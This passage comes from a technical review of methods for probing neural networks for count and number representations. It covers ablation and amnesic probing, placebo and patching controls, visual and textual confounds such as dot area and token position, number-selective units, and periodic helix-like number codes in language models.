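
### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* centres its argument on this check. It covers five kinds of four-layer network, including transformers and older recurrent networks, each trained four times on each of three tasks, for a total of 60 networks. The tasks were parity (whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even), the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects, and bracket depth from 0 to 10.

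Jiang removed one probe direction from each network's hidden states and trained a new probe on the result. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 points of the original probe's. For example, the new probe could still read bracket depth perfectly from a transformer, even though removing the direction reduced the networks' own accuracy on this task by close to a third.

Suppose, for example, that a network writes the depth d twice, so that the state is (d, d), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, d). The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second copy. If the later layers read the first copy, the network's output will also fail, and if they read the second, the output will not change. In both cases the depth is still in the state, so neither result shows whether the network could do without the depth. The same problem affects null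 results such as Dai and Fan's, in which edits to the readable part of the state left the models' answers almost unchanged. If a new probe could still recover the original count after such an edit, later layers might be able to recover it too.

Jiang therefore used the repeated removal from amnesic probing, with up to 100 of the 128 directions in each hidden state, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The loss is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that disappears:

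loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Removing one direction had lowered performance on parity and the reordering task by less than 5 percent. Repeated removal lowered performance by 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 4 percent. Most of the performance therefore depended on representations that had looked irrelevant. The contrast between single and repeated removal may be smaller than these figures suggest, because an appendix to the paper reports single-direction losses on parity of 19 percent for Mamba, a recent recurrent design, and 32 percent for the transformer. The paper does not explain why these losses differ from the earlier figure.

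For bracket depth, removing 100 random directions was already very destructive, so the fairer comparison is at 32 directions:

| Network | Loss from 32 probe directions | Loss from 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% |

The last two networks are older recurrent designs, and the evidence for them is weaker. After 100 directions had been removed, a new probe could still read the transformer's depth correctly 31 percent of the time. Position alone would give 24 percent, so much of the remaining information may have been about position rather than depth.

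One Mamba network is an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe could no longer separate odd from even, but the network still solved the parity task. The network may also store the parity in a nonlinear form, which removing linear directions wouldn't erase. Or it may get the parity from somewhere else, such as the states at other positions.

Larger networks are harder to test. Jiang fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, on parity and bracket depth. Removing up to 256 directions made the target unreadable in only 4 of 16 runs. The losses on parity were still 89 and 71 percent, compared with 1 and 2 percent when random directions were removed.

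Jiang also patched Mamba-130M near its last layer, copying the state at one position from a run with a different parity. This moved the output score for the new answer 97.5 percent of the way to its value in that run. No single probe direction there mattered to the output when ablated. The two results don't contradict each other, because patching tests whether the whole state is sufficient to change the answer, while ablation tests whether some part of it is necessary.

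The result of an intervention can also depend on the layer chosen. In four-layer Mamba networks, linear probes read bracket depth perfectly at two neighbouring layers, so chance decides which one counts as best. Removing the probe's direction lowered performance by 12 to 14 percent at one of these layers and did not lower it at the other.

### Placebo directions

Removing random directions is a weak control. In a state with thousands of values, a random direction usually has little to do with anything the network computes. A direction for the count may overlap with several related properties, and repeated removal takes out dozens of directions that might encode them. If the answer changes, the loss of one of these properties could be the cause.

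*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tested for this in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that doesn't search through future moves. The study concerns pins, in which a piece can't move because it would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than probes on an untrained model or with random labels did. The researchers then patched along a pin direction, the difference between the average states for positions with and without a pin. This changed the model's estimates of how good a position was. By the usual standards, the model would seem to use its representation of pins.

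But the researchers also tried a placebo, a direction for whether a king is in line with a piece that attacks along lines, such as a rook or bishop. This alignment is necessary for a pin but doesn't guarantee one. The placebo direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, yet it had a larger effect at the same magnitude. The original result therefore doesn't show that the model responds to pins in particular. The model's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its estimate did, so the conclusion depends on which output one measures.

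For the number of cats, a placebo could be a direction for the number of dogs or for the length of the passage. If adding the dog direction raises the model's answer about cats as much as adding the cat direction does, the model may be responding to larger quantities in general. Heinzerling and Inui found that their edits to years of birth also changed the model's answers about years of death, which suggests that this is a real risk.

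Patching along a direction can even produce an effect through a part of the state that is normally inactive. *Refit the Probe* attributes this finding to Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the first of two values contains the count, but later layers read only the second, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The states for three and five cats are (3, 0) and (5, 0). To patch the first state along the direction (1, 1), we project the difference between the states, (2, 0), onto that direction and add the result, (1, 1), which gives (4, 1). The later layers now read a 1 instead of a 0, so the answer may change even though the network never used the count in the first value. Copying the entire state would leave the second value at 0 and have no effect.

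### A test for the number of cats

A sound test of whether a model uses the count that a probe reads at layer 12 would change the hidden state along the writing direction, which is fitted from the count and its covariates to the hidden states, instead of along the probe's weights. We can then predict the size of the effect before running the experiment. If we add two steps along this direction to the state for a passage about three cats, the model should answer "5". A change of some other size would be much weaker evidence. For instance, when Zhu and colleagues patched the state at a written numeral, the answer changed by far less than it should have if the model took the whole value from that state.

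The edit should also be about as large as the changes that occur naturally. A very large edit can push the state far from any that occurred in training, so we may learn little from the model's reaction about how it normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore tests whether a steering direction still works when its size matches the change between two real activations. It compares the direction with others of the same length, including a random one and one taken from a different task. In the cat example, we would make the edit as large as the average difference between states for three and five cats, and give the dog and random directions the same length.

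If we remove the count instead of changing it, we need to train a new probe on the altered states before looking at the model's answers. If the new probe can still read the count, we have to remove more. If it can't, and the model's answers about cats get worse, we should check whether its answers to other questions about the passage also get worse, because the removal may have damaged more than the count.

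*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) comes close to this standard in a study of how a language model breaks lines of text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each character count and found the few dimensions in which these averages vary most. When they removed these dimensions at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break, which is where the count should matter. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. They then replaced the part of the hidden state in six of these dimensions with the average for a different count, which kept the edit close to natural values. This changed where the model broke the line.

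Some applied studies meet only part of the standard. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered a vision-language model along a probe's count direction and found that the model's accuracy rose, while random directions lowered it. This is evidence that the count direction affects the answer, but comparing it with a direction for a related property, such as the area the objects cover, would be a stricter test of whether the model uses the number of objects.

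## Does the probe read a count or something that varies with it?

A probe can estimate a count from any property of the input that rises or falls with it. Pictures of dots are the simplest example. Let each pixel have the value 1 if it belongs to a dot and 0 if it doesn't. If a picture contains N dots that don't overlap, and each covers a pixels, the pixels add up to

S = x₁ + x₂ + … = Na

A linear probe on the raw picture can give every pixel the weight 1/a, where a is the area of each dot in pixels. Its estimate is then the total brightness S divided by a, which equals the number of dots N. For example, five dots of 100 pixels each light up 500 pixels, and multiplying by a weight of 0.01 gives 5. The probe's R² is 1 wherever the dots are, although no network has processed the picture. If a probe on a network's hidden states does equally well on such pictures, the network may only have preserved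 their total brightness.

Using larger dots in some pictures than in others weakens this shortcut less than one might expect. Suppose that all the dots in a picture have the same area, chosen without regard to their number. The best linear estimate of N from the pixel sum then has

R² = Var(N) / (Var(N) + v²·E[N²])

where v is the standard deviation of the dot area divided by its mean, and E[N²] is the average of N². If the counts 1 to 9 are equally common, Var(N) is 6.67 and E[N²] is 31.67. With v = 0.2, R² is still 0.84, and even with v = 0.5 it is 0.46.

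### Why one set of pictures is not enough

Researchers can make the pixel sum useless by giving every picture the same total dot area A. Each of the N dots then has an area of A/N, so the size of the dots reveals their number. The total length of their edges does too. A circle of area a has a circumference of 2√(πa), so for N dots the total is

E = N · 2√(πA/N) = 2√(πAN)

Since A is constant, E rises with the square root of N. For counts from 1 to 9, a straight line fits that relationship with an R² of 0.98. A network can get a rough measure of E by averaging the responses of a single layer of edge filters over the picture, which is an ordinary operation in a vision network.

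Mixing both kinds of picture doesn't fully solve the problem. For equal circles of any size, N = E²/(4πS), so edge length and pixel sum together determine the number. On a logarithmic scale this is a linear formula:

log N = 2 log E − log S − log 4π

The formula fails for other shapes. A square has a longer perimeter than a circle of the same area, so the formula would give an estimate of 6.4 for five squares. Varying the shapes therefore tests for a shortcut that varying the sizes would miss.

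Spacing is similarly hard to separate from number. The convex hull of a set of dots is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and density is the number of dots divided by that area. Adding dots therefore raises the density unless the hull grows in proportion, so no single set of pictures can hold both constant while the number changes.

Researchers who study animals have long had this problem. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara, 2021) reviews the evidence on how animals judge quantity, including a proposal that they rely mainly on area, perimeter and density. In one experiment, bees trained with the usual procedures learned to distinguish pictures that differed in number, but further tests showed that they were using continuous quantities instead. Their behaviour had also shown the typical signs of a number sense, such as the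 distance effect, in which an animal confuses 4 with 5 more often than 4 with 8. Any noisy estimate of a quantity that rises with number will produce this effect, so the effect can't show whether an animal is using number or total area.

One can also let the covariates vary and measure how much each contributes, an approach that DeWind and colleagues developed for human judgments of number. It uses two combined quantities. Size is the total dot area multiplied by the area of one dot, and spacing is the hull area multiplied by the hull area per dot. Number, size and spacing can all vary independently. Applied to a probe, the regression is

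log ĉ = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log size + b₃ log spacing

The coefficients show which property the probe's estimate ĉ follows:

| The estimate is proportional to | b₁ (number) | b₂ (size) | b₃ (spacing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total dot area | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 / area of one dot | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| Hull area | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Density | ½ | 0 | −½ |

All five have a positive coefficient for number, so a clear effect of number isn't enough to show that the probe reads a count. The coefficients for size and spacing must also be close to 0.

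### Units that prefer a number

Much of the research on number in vision networks examines single units instead of using probes. A unit is number-selective if it responds most strongly to a particular number of objects, such as three, whatever they look like. A linear probe could easily read the number from such units. If each responded with 1 to its preferred number and 0 to all others, the probe could weight each unit by its preferred number and add up the results.

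*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a dispute about where these units come from. Nasr and colleagues found them in 2019 in the final layer of a network that had learned only to recognize objects. Kim and colleagues then found similar units in networks with random weights, and proposed that they can appear without training in object recognition. Zhang and Wu pointed out possible problems with how researchers identify the units.

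A later study by two of the researchers involved shows what the method consists of. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. They then showed it 600 pictures with zero to four dots, in three sets:

- In the standard set, all dots had the same radius.
- In the first control set, total area, density and brightness stayed constant.
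- In the second control set, the dots had random shapes, and their convex hull was a triangle where possible.

Each of the 37,632 units in the final layer before classification was tested for whether its response depended on the number of dots, the set, or a combination of the two. A unit counted as number-selective if only the number had a significant effect, at a threshold of 0.01, and 3,939 units (10.5 percent) did. A fifth of these preferred zero, and those units responded more to one dot than to two.

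Chance alone can't easily explain so many units, since about 376 of the 37,632 would seem to respond to number at this threshold even if none did. The requirement that a unit show no effect of the set is weaker, because the test could miss a real effect. If the pictures were divided equally, there were only 40 for each combination of number and set, so a unit that responded partly to dot size could pass. A stricter study would choose the units on one batch of pictures and measure the effect of the covariates on a much larger one.

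Nasr and Nieder also trained a classifier on the selective units to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was about as accurate on each control set alone, at 79.3 and 80.3 percent. This is good evidence that the classifier was not relying on total area, since one to four dots cover the same total area in the first control set.

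The evidence for zero is less convincing, although the classifier was right in 96.6 percent of the trials that involved it. An empty picture has no dot area to match with the other pictures, so zero can always be identified by the absence of any bright region or edge. Nasr and Nieder report that removing the zero-preferring units specifically impaired judgments of zero. But the added classifier made these judgments, and it had learned to rely on the selective units. The experiment doesn't show that these units matter for the network's own output, which is the name of an object.

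### What an untrained network shows

Nasr and Nieder found 6,364 number-selective units (16.9 percent) in their network before any training, more than they found after training. The number of such units therefore does not measure what a network has learned.

A result like this shows that the architecture and the pictures are enough to produce number-selective units without training. This is less surprising given that random filters also respond to dots and their edges, and later layers combine those responses over increasingly large parts of the picture. A third of the selective units in the untrained network preferred zero, and the rest favoured the ends of the range more than in the trained network. Nasr and Nieder interpret this as a bias towards units whose responses simply rise or fall with number. We would expect such a bias if the units responded to something like the amount of edge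 in the picture.

However, training can still add something even when an untrained network does well. In the same comparison, the average responses of selective units were about eight times as variable in the untrained network as in the trained one. The probe also may not have done the counting, because the random layers have already transformed the picture. An untrained network provides a baseline for the effect of training, but testing whether units in either network respond to number or to a covariate such as area requires pictures that separate the two.

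Mistry and colleagues investigated what happens to the units when a network learns to judge number. They used a network with four main layers, modelled on areas of the brain and already trained to recognize objects, and taught it to classify pictures of one to nine dots. Across eight kinds of picture, they balanced the relationships between number and total area, dot size, hull and density, so that no single property went with number throughout. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 13.1 percent, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing, to 99.6 percent. (The low starting figure doesn't show that number was undecodable, since the earlier studies had all trained a separate classifier to read it out.)

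Most of the original number-selective units did not stay selective for the same number after this training. In the last of the four layers, only 2.9 percent did, while 80 percent were no longer selective and 17 percent had switched to another number. When Mistry and colleagues disconnected the units with unchanged selectivity from the output, accuracy stayed at 99.7 percent, but it fell to 25 percent when they disconnected all the other units.

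The network's later ability therefore doesn't seem to depend on the units that appear without training on number. The ablation itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 50 units survived by the strict definition, or 0.2 percent of a layer of roughly 25,000. Removing any 50 units might have had little effect, and keeping only 50, whichever they were, might have been just as damaging.

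After training, the network classified number almost perfectly, yet 86 percent of the units in its last layer responded to both number and the kind of picture. A network can represent number well with few units that respond only to number. Suppose one unit's response is N + s and another's is N − s, where N is the number of dots and s depends on their size. Neither unit responds only to number, but a linear probe that averages the two responses recovers N exactly. A probe tested across several sets of pictures would detect this representation of number, which the test for selective units would miss.

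Training also made the last layer much less sensitive to the covariates. Mistry and colleagues checked whether ordering the numbers by each number-selective unit's response gave the same ranking in all eight kinds of picture. Their measure of agreement, on which 1 means identical rankings, rose from 0.34 to 0.91 in the last layer but hardly changed in the three earlier layers. This agreement is better evidence that the layer represents number than the existence of number-selective units, because it directly compares responses to the same numbers under different covariates.

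### Photographs and a larger decoder

In photographs, researchers can't choose the area and spacing of the objects, and the background may also reveal their number. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) gave photographs with one to seven labelled objects to AlexNet, an early object-recognition network with 1,000 output units, one for each kind of object it can recognize. They selected 61 units whose average response rose or fell steadily with the number of objects. They then trained a second network, with a hidden layer of 2,000 units, to estimate the number of objects from the responses of these units to 28,000 photographs.

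This decoder has about 126,000 adjustable numbers, whereas a linear probe on the same 61 values would have 62. If the decoder's hidden units are nonlinear, as is usual, it can combine the responses in ways that a single unit of AlexNet couldn't. For example, it might predict a high number when the responses for "bus" and "traffic light" are both strong, because together they indicate a busy street, and busy streets tend to contain many labelled objects. The decoder's success therefore doesn't show that AlexNet had made the number easy to extract.

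Even with this decoder, the estimates were rough. On 1,050 new photographs, the average estimate generally rose with the number of objects, but three and four were the only neighbouring numbers whose averages differed significantly. Even the averages for five and seven didn't differ significantly. On the training photographs, the averages for all neighbouring numbers did, so some of what the decoder had learned applied only to those photographs.

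Wu and colleagues then blacked out parts of the photographs to find out what the decoder was using. On the full photographs, it chose correctly 72 percent of the time when comparing two whose object counts differed by three. This fell to 66 percent when they blacked out the backgrounds. When they blacked out the objects instead, the decoder did worse than on the full photographs but still better than chance. Some of its performance must therefore come from the setting, or perhaps from the black patches, since these also vary with the number of objects.

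To control for area, the researchers made pictures of one to seven objects cut out of photographs, keeping the total area approximately the same. The average response of AlexNet's output units still rose with the number of objects. It also rose when they filled the outlines with random noise, so the effect doesn't depend on recognizable objects. But the decoder no longer distinguished the numbers when noise replaced the objects in the real photographs and the backgrounds were black. It had been trained only on normal photographs, so it may have failed because these pictures were so different. A decoder trained on them might still have distinguished the numbers.

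### Length and position in text

In text, the obvious covariate is length, which researchers can hold fixed while they vary the count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, a study of how language models count with and without written reasoning. They inserted records into essays, each a sentence giving one city's audit score, and shortened the essays to keep each passage at the intended number of tokens. They then asked the model how many records the passage contained.

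Even when passages all have the same length, two other quantities can vary with the number of records. The first is the total number of tokens in the records. If each record takes 20 tokens, N records take 20N. This total is like the total area of the dots in a picture, and a network that only averages over the passage could preserve it. Using records of different lengths would weaken the relationship between this total and N, just as using dots of different sizes weakens the relationship between area and number. The second quantity is the position of the last record. For their probing experiments, Shan and colleagues chose ten places in each essay and filled the first N, so the last record tends to come later when N is larger.

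Position is an even stronger clue to the running count. The researchers trained ridge probes on the hidden state at the end of each record to predict how many records had appeared so far. The probes reached an R² of 0.910 for Qwen3-8B and 0.827 for Gemma-4-E4B, an open model from Google.

We can estimate how far position alone would get a probe. Suppose the ten places are scattered evenly at random and fill up from the front. On average, the k-th is then k/11 of the way through the available text. The passages contain 1 to 10 records equally often, so the first record occurs in all of them and the tenth in only a tenth of them. With these frequencies, the variance of k is 6, the average of k(11 − k) is 22, and a linear estimate of k from position has

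R² = Var(k) / (Var(k) + E[k(11 − k)]/12) = 6 / (6 + 22/12) ≈ 0.77

The last term is the random variation in where the k-th record falls, measured in records. A probe given only the position would therefore leave 23 percent of the variance unexplained. The Qwen probe left 9 percent, so it probably used something else as well. The Gemma probe left 17 percent, which is not much better than position alone. Fitting a position-only probe to the same records and comparing the errors would make this more certain.

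### Counts in a written list

When the models reasoned before answering, they usually listed the records one by one. Shan and colleagues compared the hidden states at the end of each listed item with those at the records in the passage. They used a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training states for each running count and assigns a new state to the closest average. For Qwen, the classifier correctly identified the running count 98 percent of the time in the list and 46 percent in the passage.

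The list makes the task much easier, though. For this comparison, the researchers chose only lists with consecutive numbers, in which the seventh line starts with a written "7". A classifier that recognizes this numeral in the hidden state doesn't need a count. Shan and colleagues say both the numbering and the position may contribute. On the full range of lists, accuracy was 59 percent for Qwen and 72 percent for Gemma. On lists without any numbers, where guessing would give 10 percent, it was 70 percent for Qwen and 48 percent for Gemma. These experiments used different layers and passages, so the differences in accuracy don't measure the effect of numbering, but the classifiers clearly don't depend on written numerals alone.

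The researchers also trained two small transformers from scratch, which show the effect of position more clearly. Each received 256 shuffled characters and had to count how often any of three target characters occurred. One model answered immediately. The other first wrote out the targets it found, with a separator before each, so every occurrence added exactly two tokens to its list. Because everything before the list always had the same length, the k-th character in the list stood at position

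p = 263 + 2k

and its running count was (p − 263)/2. In this model's lists, the running count and the position contain exactly the same information.

After only 200 training steps, a classifier could identify the running count in correct lists with 74 percent accuracy, though the model's attention had hardly begun to pick out the targets. At step 400, the model got the final count right only 12 percent of the time when it wrote its own list, which is about chance. By the end of training it was right 95 percent of the time, but the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 31 percent. Shan and colleagues suggest that the early success may reflect the regular structure of the list, in which case the classifier was most accurate when it was reading something other than the result of counting.

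The final count has the same problem. At the answer token, a classifier identified the total with 99 percent accuracy in the model that wrote a list and 24 percent in the model that didn't. The answer comes at position 265 + 2N in the first model, where N is the total, and always at position 263 in the second, so only the first can get the total from the length of its list.

An intervention partly tests whether the models used this clue. Shan and colleagues set all the hidden states in the list to zero but kept the tokens in place, so the length of the list stayed the same. The small model's accuracy fell from 95 to 59 percent. The remaining accuracy may come from the length, since the small model that had to answer without a list was right only 21 percent of the time. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention reduced accuracy from 97 to 1 percent, which suggests that Qwen could not answer correctly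 from the length alone.

### Inputs on which the count and the covariate disagree

Shuffled labels can't separate the count from a covariate that always goes with it, so researchers need different inputs. They can, for example, vary the length of the items. If each item has between 2 and 10 tokens, with every length equally likely, the position at the end of an item no longer determines how many items there have been. But that position still predicts the running count from 1 to 10 with an R² of about 0.89, because the differences in length partly average out. Random variation helps, but researchers need to choose the inputs more deliberately.

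Adding or removing filler text changes an item's position without changing its number. Shan and colleagues used this in a patching experiment on passages with ten records and lists without numbers. They copied the hidden states for, say, the sixth item in a list to the fifth item in another run. They had deleted filler from the passage so that both items were at the same position. Qwen then continued with the seventh city in 24 of 30 cases, and Gemma in 21 of 30. When they replaced the states with the run's own, this happened in 0 cases for Qwen and 2 for Gemma.

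Because the positions matched, a difference in absolute position can't explain the result. But the copied states also contained the name of the sixth city, and a model could find the next city without counting, by looking for the record that follows that city's record in the passage. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment transfers the record's content along with the progress through the list.

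Testing a probe on another kind of item can show how much it depends on the items it was trained on. Shan and colleagues trained classifiers for the final count on passages about cities and applied them to passages about flowers. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell from 67 to 50 percent for Qwen and from 58 to 43 percent for Gemma. When they reasoned first, it fell only from 100 to 98 percent for Qwen and stayed at 70 percent for Gemma. The classifiers therefore don't depend entirely on the names of cities, and after written reasoning they hardly seem to depend on them at all. But changing the passages tests for a covariate only if it changes how the covariate relates to the count. A list of eight flowers is still longer than a list of three, so a classifier that used length would transfer just as well.

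Some neurons in frogs and toads respond only after a certain number of sound pulses, but they also need particular intervals between the pulses. Because their response changes when the timing does, Lorenzi and colleagues doubt that these are true counting neurons.

The most informative inputs are those on which the count and the covariate suggest different answers. Let c be the true count and p the count that would be typical for the covariate, such as the usual number of cats in a passage of that length. We can fit

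ĉ = b₀ + b₁c + b₂p

to the probe's estimates on passages in which c and p vary independently. A probe that reads the count will have b₁ close to 1 and b₂ close to 0, and one that reads length will have the reverse. For a passage with three cats and the usual length for eight, the first would estimate 3 and the second 8. An estimate of 5 or 6 would suggest that it uses both.

The properties we need to vary depend on the experiment. For dots, we could train the probe on pictures with a constant dot size and test it on pictures with a constant total area and on random shapes. If the probe still gives the right numbers, but probes on the pixels and on an untrained network don't, area and edge length are unlikely explanations, and training has contributed something. For photographs, we could paste different numbers of objects onto the same background. For written lists, we could reorder the records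 so that the same city comes fourth in one list and sixth in another, and add filler to keep it at the same position in the text. Neither the city nor its position in the text could then explain estimates of 4 and 6.

In rows of identical items, the token position determines the count. Adding rows with items of a second length would be enough to change that. Four items of six tokens and six items of four tokens both end at token 24. A probe that reads the count would estimate 4 for the first row and 6 for the second, while a probe that reads only the position would give the same estimate for both.

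## Does a failed linear probe show that the number is absent?

As the clock-face example showed, a linear regression probe reads a number well only if the number rises steadily along some direction in the hidden state. If the network stores the number in another format, R² can be close to 0 even though the hidden state identifies the number exactly. R² can also be low because the layer stores too many other features or the probe had too few training examples.

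### Ten digits on a circle

Suppose that a hidden state consists of two values, and the network places each digit k from 0 to 9 at the point

(cos 36k°, sin 36k°)

The ten digits are then evenly spaced around a circle. The best linear regression on the two values is

k̂ = 4.5 − cos 36k° − 3.08 sin 36k°

and it produces these estimates:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
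| Estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

A weighted sum changes along only one direction. The digits 0 and 4 are equally far along it, so they get the same estimate, as do 1 and 3. The estimates have a variance of 1/(2 sin² 18°), or about 5.24, and the digits have a variance of 8.25, so R² is about 0.635. Rounding the estimates gives the wrong digit every time, except that 4 and 5 get estimates of 3.5 and 5.5, which could round either way.

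A multiclass linear probe can classify all ten digits correctly by using each digit's position on the circle as that digit's row of weights. The correct digit then scores 1, and no other digit scores above cos 36°, or about 0.81.

Now suppose the network reads numbers from 0 to 99 but stores only the last digit on this circle, so that 7, 17 and 97 share a point. A regression on the full number still explains 5.24 of the variance, but the total variance is now 833.25, so R² falls to about 0.006. A multiclass probe for the last digit would still never make a mistake, so the low R² does not show that the network stores nothing about the number.

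A linear probe can have a low R² even if the network represents every number at a different point. For example, if the hidden state encodes the numbers from 0 to 99 as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 100, it identifies each number, but the probe's R² is only 0.62. If the hidden state also had a component proportional to the number, R² would be 1.

### Helices and waves in language models

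Language models do seem to use codes of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, GPT-J, they found that the hidden states for successive integers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. From 0 to 99, the states also move roughly along a straight line. They combined the line and the circles into a generalized helix:

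h(a) = c₀a + Σ [c_T cos(2πa/T) + d_T sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here a is the number, and c₀, c_T and d_T are lists of weights fitted to the hidden states. With a single circle, this would be an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase.

The formula predicts the hidden state from the number, so it has no decoding accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by activation patching instead. They ran the model on one addition problem, replaced the state at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the output score for the new answer rose. They compared this with patching in the actual state and several other approximations. At the best layer for each, the scores rose by:

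| What they patched in | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Actual hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The circles had almost as much effect as the whole helix, so for addition the model seems to rely mainly on the part of the representation that a linear regression recovers poorly. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. For whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so the models may use another structure for these tasks.

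GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. The main direction of variation in its number representations has a sharp break at 100, so a linear probe could work on numbers up to 99 and fail on a range that crosses 100.

### Probes that match the code

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe for periodic codes. They studied the input embeddings of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all of which have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999. Each number therefore has only one vector per model, which rules out an ordinary multiclass probe for unseen numbers. The sinusoidal probe avoids this problem as follows:

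1. A learned matrix reduces the embedding to 100 values.
2. A fixed table gives a list of sines and cosines for every number from 0 to 999.
3. A second learned matrix converts each number's list into 100 values.
4. The probe chooses the number whose values best match those from the embedding.

The table already has an entry for 580, so the probe can output 580 even if that number's embedding was left out of training. Kadlčík and colleagues compared this probe with a linear regression, a regression on the logarithm, and a version of the same probe with binary digits in the table. They used 20-fold cross-validation, testing the probes in each fold on 50 numbers left out of training.

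The sinusoidal probe was generally the most accurate, and nearly perfect for most models. For the smallest Llama 3 model, it was 99.6 percent accurate, misreading only the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers checked that the probes scored 0 on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the sinusoidal table can't produce such results by itself.

Kadlčík and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim of Zhu and colleagues that language models encode numbers linearly. But they count only exact answers, which is a very hard test for a regression. On numbers from 0 to 999, a probe with normally distributed errors needs a typical error of about 0.3, or an R² of about 0.999999, for its predictions to round to the right number 90 percent of the time. The GloVe regression of Wallace and colleagues had a typical error of 23, so its predictions would round to the right number less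 than 2 percent of the time. The log-value probe of Yuchi and colleagues had a median error of 2.3 percent, which is about 13 for a number near 580. A helix is consistent with both results, since its line gives the approximate size of a number and its circles help to identify the number exactly.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested sinusoidal probes on every layer of six models. The numbers appeared in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and those used for testing were not in the training data. Accuracy was above 80 percent in all but two cases and above 90 percent in most. The weakest results came mainly from the first and last layers, where the models spread the information over many more features.

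The follow-up also shows how an unsuitable tool can make a number seem absent. A model splits a long number into several tokens, and the researchers tried to recover the earlier pieces from the hidden state at the last one. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a sinusoidal probe recovered the piece just before the last with 99 percent accuracy. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that applies a linear map and then the model's output head to a hidden state, recovered number pieces from at most two tokens back, with only about 50 percent accuracy. The sinusoidal probe's accuracy was close to 0 for the fifth piece back. That piece might be missing from the state, or the model might store it in a form that this probe can't read.

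A periodic pattern doesn't guarantee that a multiclass linear probe will work. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers, older recurrent networks and word embeddings all develop patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but that a linear classifier can read a number's remainder after division by the period in only some of these systems. For example, if a network stored only cos(36k°) for each number k, the pattern would repeat every ten numbers, but numbers ending in 1 and 9 would have the same value, so a probe couldn't tell them apart.

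### The leading digit of a sum

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared probes on a number that the model has to compute. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, additions such as "327+471" and probed the hidden state at the equals sign for the hundreds digit of the model's answer. They trained on 560 problems, tested on 240, and used four probes:

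- a linear regression, rounded to the nearest digit
- a multiclass linear probe
- a circular probe, which uses two lists of weights to place the state on a plane and converts its angle into a digit
- a nonlinear network with 512 hidden units

The linear regression had low accuracy at every layer, while the other three probes reached about 92 percent in the last few layers. Sun and colleagues describe the regression's low accuracy as a failure of the linear probe, but the multiclass probe is also linear, and it did about as well as the nonlinear network. The digit was therefore linearly decodable as a category, though not as a quantity that increases along a line.

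Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 values in each hidden state, so the regression had far more weights than training problems. That may have lowered its accuracy, but the circular probe had twice as many weights and the same training data.

The researchers also trained the probes on additions with numbers of three to five digits and applied them to word problems that the model solved step by step in its own words. The best accuracy at any layer was:

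| Probe | Digit in the model's answer | Digit in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Circular | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| Nonlinear network | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| Multiclass linear | 87.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing one of the ten digits at random would be right 10 percent of the time, so the regression did worse than chance. We would expect this from a circular code, where rounding the estimates almost never gives the right digit. However, the change from plain sums to word problems may also have shifted all the estimates.

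The circular probe did much worse here than the multiclass probe, even though the two had been about equally accurate on plain additions. The circular probe alone would have made the digit seem much harder to read from these hidden states than it was.

### More features than dimensions

A linear probe can also fail when the network represents the number along a single direction, because other features' directions may overlap with it. This overlap occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

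Suppose that a hidden state has two values and that each passage mentions only one kind of animal. The network writes the number of cats along (1, 0), dogs along (0, 1) and birds along (1, 1):

| Passage | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Five cats | (5, 0) |
| Five dogs | (0, 5) |
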